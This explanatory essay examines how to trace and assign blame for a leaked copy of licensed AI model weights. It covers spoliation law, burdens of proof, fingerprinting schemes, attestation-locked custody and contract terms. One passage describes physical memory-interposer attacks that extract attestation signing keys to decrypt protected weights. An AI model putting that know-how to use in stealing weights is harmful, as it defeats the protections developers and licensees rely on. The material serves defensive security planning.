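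Steyn found that the loss of each copy of the chat was probably deliberate. Neither explanation for the losses was likely by itself, and the full chat was unavailable only because both copies were gone. She also inferred that the missing data would have supported Rooney's case, according to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022).

Steyn cited an eighteenth-century case that used the same reasoning. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality that would fit the setting.

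The argument from two losses could apply to Birch and its host, but only if the losses were unrelated. Suppose each has a 1 in 20 chance of losing its logs by accident. If those accidents are independent, the chance of both happening is 1 in 400, so losing both sets of logs would be suspicious. But if a single ransomware attack could destroy both sets, the chance of losing both could be close to 1 in 20.

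American federal courts have a more detailed rule for lost electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It applies only if a party should have kept the records for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and can't restore or replace them from any source. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The court can presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them.

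The reason for the loss therefore makes a large difference to Birch.

| What happened to Birch's logs | Probable result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Birch deleted them after 90 days as usual, before anyone could foresee a dispute | No penalty, because Birch had no duty to keep them for a lawsuit |
| Birch received the developer's letter but forgot to turn off automatic deletion | Measures to repair the harm, such as letting the developer present evidence about the loss |
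| Birch's managers wiped them after receiving the letter | The court may presume that the logs were unfavourable, or decide the case against Birch |
| An attacker destroyed them despite reasonable protection | No penalty, because the rule requires reasonable steps and not perfect ones |

The English approach is less mechanical, but it led to a similar place in Vardy's case because Steyn found that the deletion was deliberate.

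Even a deliberate deletion doesn't prove that Birch leaked the weights. Its managers might have wiped the logs to hide that they had ignored a security update for six weeks. A court could then fairly presume that the logs were unfavourable to Birch, but they could have shown that Birch was careless and that someone else took the file. Steyn had a firmer basis for her inference because the missing material was a private conversation between the two people under suspicion, and Rooney's post had named the invented stories they were likely to have discussed. Before inferring that Birch's managers leaked the weights, a court should ask what the missing records would probably have contained.

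### What each solution would mean for Birch

The cases and laws suggest three ways to divide the burden of proof. The accuser may have to prove everything, as Rooney did. The holder may have to give a concrete account before the accuser must prove the rest, as in Germany. Or the holder may have to bear the loss, which for Birch would mean having accepted strict liability in its contract. The table applies each approach to a claim by Birch that an intruder stole its copy.

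| Birch's response to the match | Developer proves everything | Birch must give an account | Birch bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone must have hacked us", with no details | Birch wins unless the developer has other evidence | The court can treat the accusation as admitted | Birch pays |
| Birch names the server and the date, lists everyone with access and hands over its logs | Birch wins unless the developer can disprove the account | The developer has to prove its accusation, as in the previous column | Birch pays |
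| Birch wipes the logs after the developer's first letter | The court may infer that the logs would have hurt Birch | Birch has failed to give an account and probably loses | Birch pays |

Making the developer prove everything protects Birch best against a false accusation. But it also gives a guilty licensee a reason to say as little as possible, since Birch and its host have nearly all the evidence. Discovery reduces this problem in England and the United States. German courts give an accuser much less access to the other side's documents, which helps explain why they require the subscriber to provide information instead.

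A duty to give an account seems the best fit for an accusation that Birch leaked the weights on purpose. Birch can say where its copies were, who could read them, what it searched and which records are missing, but it can't be expected to name the thief, because a skilled intruder may leave no trace. If its account is honest, the developer should still have to prove the accusation. The main danger is that a disorganised company might fail to give a full account and be treated as a deliberate leaker. It would be fairer to count an incomplete account mainly as evidence of poor custody, and to infer a deliberate leak only when a company refuses to say what it knows.

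The developer should have the same duty, since the thief may have taken the copy from its servers. If it wants Birch to list everyone who could read the file, it should produce its own list too.

Making Birch bear the loss would avoid the question of who took the copy, so an order to pay wouldn't answer it.

No contract could give a prosecutor a similar shortcut. In the earlier example, a motive and a false account together raised the chance of a deliberate leak by Birch's managers to 61% at most. An English civil court might accept that as more likely than not, although judges are wary of deciding cases on bare percentages. A criminal court would have to acquit, and it could convict someone only with proof of what that person had done.

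## How can developers and licensees prepare for a traced leak?

Most of the evidence that could show who took Birch's copy has to exist before the leak, and the developer and Birch can arrange for some of it when they sign the licence. Finer fingerprints help show where the copy was when someone took it. Encryption tied to approved machines reduces the number of people who could have taken it. Agreed rules on records and investigations help establish who took it, whether they meant to, and who is answerable.

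### A separate mark for each place

The developer could give Birch separately fingerprinted copies for the host's servers, the backup site, each office and the test machine. If the leaked file carries the test machine's fingerprint, the investigator can start with the people who had access to that machine.

A match that only identifies Birch doesn't change the odds between the explanations that involve Birch, but a match that identifies which of Birch's copies leaked can. Using the earlier invented figures, suppose Birch has two copies with different marks, one at its host and one on its own test machine. Suppose also that the chance of taking the host's copy is 90% for a dishonest host or contractor, 60% for an outside intruder, 50% for Birch's managers and 30% for a lone employee.

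| Explanation | One mark for all of Birch | The host's copy leaked | The test machine's copy leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' decision | 5% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| Lone employee | 25% | 12.3% | 44.9% |
| Contractor or host | 30% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Outside intruder | 40% | 39.3% | 41.0% |

The finer mark makes it much easier to decide whether to look first at the host or at Birch's engineers, but it hardly changes the estimate for the managers, because they could take any copy.

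The trace also identifies only the place for which the developer issued the copy. If an engineer copies the weights to the test machine from the host's servers because a fresh download is slow, a theft from the test machine will look like a theft from the host.

Digital cinemas have used this approach on a large scale. DCI's *Digital Cinema System Specification v. 1.3*, which a consortium of Hollywood studios published in 2018, requires cinema players to hide a forensic mark of at least 35 bits in the picture and sound during playback. Sixteen of the bits record the time in 15-minute steps, and the time stamps repeat only once a year. The other 19 bits are a serial number with about 524,000 possible values, more than enough for the roughly 150,000 screens that Cinepedia, an online guide to digital cinema, counts worldwide. Every five-minute segment must contain all 35 bits, though an investigator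 may need up to 30 minutes of a recording to read them.

Suppose someone in the audience films the screen, and the mark in the pirated copy gives 8:15 p.m. on March 14 and player number 212,406. The manufacturer's database links that number to one player, and the studio then needs a record of where that player is installed to identify the auditorium and the showing. But the mark would be the same whichever of 200 people in the audience held the camera, or if the projectionist did. Under the specification, investigators are expected to combine marks with logs, and a cinema could add ticket sales and what its staff remember.

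These figures may have changed since 2018. The cinema technology forum ISDCF discussed version 1.5.0 in May 2026. Its *Main Meeting Notes* (2026) list no changes that affect the forensic mark, but the list covers only changes since version 1.4.5.

A cinema mark includes the time because the player adds it during the showing. A developer adds a fingerprint before delivery, so it can't show when someone stole the weights. The developer could narrow down the date by replacing Birch's copies every month with newly marked ones. The mark would then show the month of the theft if Birch reliably deleted the old copies, but only the earliest possible month if an old copy survived in a backup.

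### What more marks cost

Extra copies need surprisingly few extra secret pairs. Nasery and colleagues prove that a developer can identify at least one of the copies that someone has pooled if the number of pairs is large enough. The number required grows in proportion to

*2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)*

where *N* is the number of copies issued, *K* is the largest number that anyone might pool, and *δ* is the chance of failure that the developer accepts. Suppose there are 20 licensees and *δ* is 0.001. Giving each licensee five copies instead of one raises *N* from 20 to 100, but the number of pairs by only about 16%. Replacing all the copies monthly for a year would bring *N* to 1,200 and the increase to about 41%.

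A thief who gets into Birch's network may find all five copies there and compare them. Raising *K* from three to five to cover this multiplies the number of pairs the guarantee requires by about 770, though that is a worst-case bound and far fewer pairs may be enough in practice. *BlackCATT* (2026), which covers models that several organisations train together, also warns that a unique mark in each copy doesn't by itself survive people combining copies.

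The developer could limit the damage by putting one set of pairs in all of Birch's copies and a smaller set unique to each copy. Nasery and colleagues assume that people who pool copies have to give any answer that all the copies share. If that holds, the shared pairs would still identify Birch after the thief had combined all five, and the developer would lose only the ability to tell which copies were used. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead makes combined copies of image generators unusable, partly because existing marks in such models may hold too little information to trace pooled copies. That seems less of a problem for language models, which can hold many thousands of pairs.

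Making the copies also takes work. With query-answer pairs, the developer has to fine-tune each copy separately and check that it still performs well. The add-ons that Liu and colleagues merge in seconds would take much less work. With either method, Birch has to tell the developer whenever it moves a copy or opens a site, and errors in a finer register would probably start with this paperwork.

### Weights that unlock only on approved machines

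A cinema player decrypts a film inside tamper-resistant hardware, and only if the studio has listed the equipment as trusted. Developers can protect model weights in a similar way with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the machine's operating system never has the keys. The hardware can also perform attestation, which means producing a signed statement of which software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check the software before trusting it.

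In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models in such environments, released an open specification for this purpose called the Weight Custody Manifest. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes the process. For Birch's copy, it would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a manifest, which lists the conditions for unlocking them. These include a measurement of each approved version of the software that runs the model. A measurement is an identifier that changes if anyone changes the software.
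2. The developer and a custodian, which runs the service that releases the key, both sign the manifest.
3. Birch's host loads the encrypted file and starts the approved software in a protected environment.
4. The software asks the custodian's service for the key, and the service replies with a challenge that works only once.
5. The processor signs a statement that contains the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the graphics processor supplies evidence too.
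6. The service checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates, whether the evidence is fresh, and whether the measurement is on the approved list.
7. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the software that made the request can read it. If anything differs, it sends no key.

The software also has to renew its permission at agreed intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop running the model and erase the key.

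The measure should help most in identifying who took the copy. An engineer at Birch or an administrator at the host could copy the encrypted file but not run it. The custodian's record of when it released the key, and to which software, would also be outside Birch's control, unlike most of the logs in an ordinary investigation.

How well it works in practice is less certain. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Two independent builds of its software also produced identical output across 5,948 files, which suggests that others can reproduce the software but isn't evidence that the design is secure.

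The public demonstration tests much less. It runs the key service and the model's software in one ordinary Python program, with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the service released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. All 91 accompanying checks pass, but they use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. Siddique calls them "a reference self-test, not independent certification". Almost three months after the release, no independent assessment seems to be public, so readers have only OPAQUE's account of the hardware results.

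Independent studies of the underlying hardware have mixed findings. *πCreds* (2026) reports that many language models run only slightly slower in protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100, the chip OPAQUE used, doesn't encrypt its own main memory, though its successors do.

Physical attacks are the more serious problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and both attacks use this repetition to extract secrets. A fix requires new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* describes as unrealistic for now. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says that TEE.fail costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes, and that an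 insider at the data centre could let the attacker in.

The secrets can include the key the processor uses to sign its statements. A thief who had that key could make an ordinary computer pass as an approved machine, receive the key to the weights and decrypt Birch's copy. The custodian's record would show a normal release. Pogorelec reports that no one can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

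If Birch's copy leaked despite such protection, the investigator would suspect engineers with ordinary access much less and people who could open the server's case more. The approved software might have a function that exports the weights, which Siddique warns would still work inside the protected environment. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds two more gaps, vulnerable software and a compromised administrator of the key service. The developer would also deserve more attention, because it approved the software and had Birch's marked copy in readable form before encrypting it.

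### What to agree before a leak

The developer and Birch can also agree in advance on what happens after a match. The table lists the steps of one possible agreement, with the closest existing example of each.

| Step | Existing example | Possible term in Birch's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Cinema players must keep their security logs even after detecting tampering | Birch and the developer keep records of who read the weight file for at least five years |
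| Give prompt notice | Mistral's terms require customers to report unauthorised access immediately | The developer must also tell Birch promptly about a match |
| Bring in an outsider | Fireworks hired Unit 42 after a breach | Both sides choose the investigator when they sign |
| Hear the other side | Rooney lost her public-interest defence because she hadn't asked Vardy for a response | Birch gets 14 days to answer before any penalty or public naming |
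| Match the penalty to the fault | EU payment law limits a customer's loss unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent | Birch owes less for a theft it couldn't reasonably have prevented |

Of the examples, only Mistral's duty to give notice comes from a licence for model weights. The rule on cinema logs comes from DCI's specification, and the other three come from a company's practice, a libel case and a law on payments. The terms in the right-hand column are proposals.

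The important records are small enough to keep for five years. At 1,000 bytes per entry, the 520 or so routine reads a year in the earlier example would take up about half a megabyte. Network logs are far larger, so Birch could limit those to entries for large outgoing transfers. NVIDIA lists logging rules among the things the parties should agree on, but leaves retention to the company whose data the model processes. A developer that wants old logs after a leak therefore has to ask in the contract for them to be kept.

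The two sides should also agree on what a log entry contains. ISO's *Digital cinema (D-cinema) operations* (2009) sets a standard for cinemas. It defines log records meant to provide forensic information about security events, but not how devices store the records or send them to each other. A similar standard for weight files would let an investigator compare Birch's logs with its host's without first working out what each entry means.

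If Birch deletes its network logs after 90 days, the investigation loses another day of logs for each day the developer waits to tell Birch about a match. But a letter to Birch could also prompt a guilty manager to start deleting evidence. The developer can reduce that risk by asking the host to preserve its records at the same time, so that no single company can erase everything.

The investigator should have access to the developer's systems as well as Birch's and the host's. The developer may hesitate to reveal its secret query-response pairs, since a pair may become public once someone has used it in a test, as Nasery and colleagues point out. A copy contains about 500 pairs, so the developer could show the investigator 50 and keep the rest for later leaks.

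While waiting 14 days for Birch's answer, the developer could immediately stop sending it new copies, as a precaution that both sides had agreed not to treat as a finding of guilt. If the leaked model is dangerous, the developer could warn the public about it without naming the licensee. Andrew Kosove's name was in the press two days after *The Hateful Eight* leaked, so the agreement should also require the investigator and both companies' staff to stay silent.

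Graded penalties need a rule for cases where nobody finds out who took the copy, which may well be the most common. Birch could then owe what its custody duties require, such as the cost of the investigation or a capped sum for missing records, and the developer could agree not to call Birch the leaker. The contract could reserve unlimited damages for a deliberate leak by Birch or a theft that its managers knew about and hid. Without such a rule, the developer would have a reason to argue for the worst explanation, because it would be paid only if that explanation were accepted.

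### Watching staff and paying for it

Birch's engineers may reasonably object to their employer recording what they do in case a file leaks. The cinema industry has recently moved towards recording less. DCI's 2018 specification required an identifier for the person operating the theatre's control system. According to ISDCF's notes, version 1.5.0 drops that requirement and no longer requires the control system to collect playback logs within 24 hours. The notes don't give a reason, and the change may have more to do with the burden on cinemas than with privacy.

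Birch can limit the intrusion by recording who opens or exports the weight file, but not what people type or email. It doesn't have to send these records to the developer. In NVIDIA's scheme, the model provider has no access to the customer's operational logs. An outside investigator could examine Birch's records after a match and pass on only what concerns the leak.

Cost is a harder objection for a small licensee. A university laboratory might have to replace its servers to get the protected hardware, and it may have nobody who can run the key checks. Those expenses would probably exceed the cost of the slight loss of speed. A developer could let such customers use a model on the developer's machines instead of giving them a copy. A leak then couldn't be traced to the laboratory, because it would hold no weights. This won't suit researchers who need to study or change the weights. For them,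 keeping a single copy on one machine with a short list of users would be much cheaper than attestation and would still make an investigation far easier.

Good records can also create false confidence. If every read of the file came from an authorised engineer during working hours, the log is mainly evidence against a clumsy intruder, so it should make an insider somewhat more likely. Birch's managers may instead conclude that none of their staff took the file. The signing-key attack creates the same problem with hardware evidence, because the custodian's log would look perfect even if a technician at the data centre had helped a thief extract the key.

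Limiting routine access to the weight file would help more than adding logs, because ordinary work would no longer look like theft. Engineers rarely need to read the file if they can test and use the model through the serving software. Birch could then require a second person to approve each export. Instead of 520 routine reads a year, there might be a dozen exports, each with two names and a stated reason, and an investigator could check every one. Two dishonest colleagues could still approve each other's theft, but an engineer acting alone would have to break a rule to take the copy.
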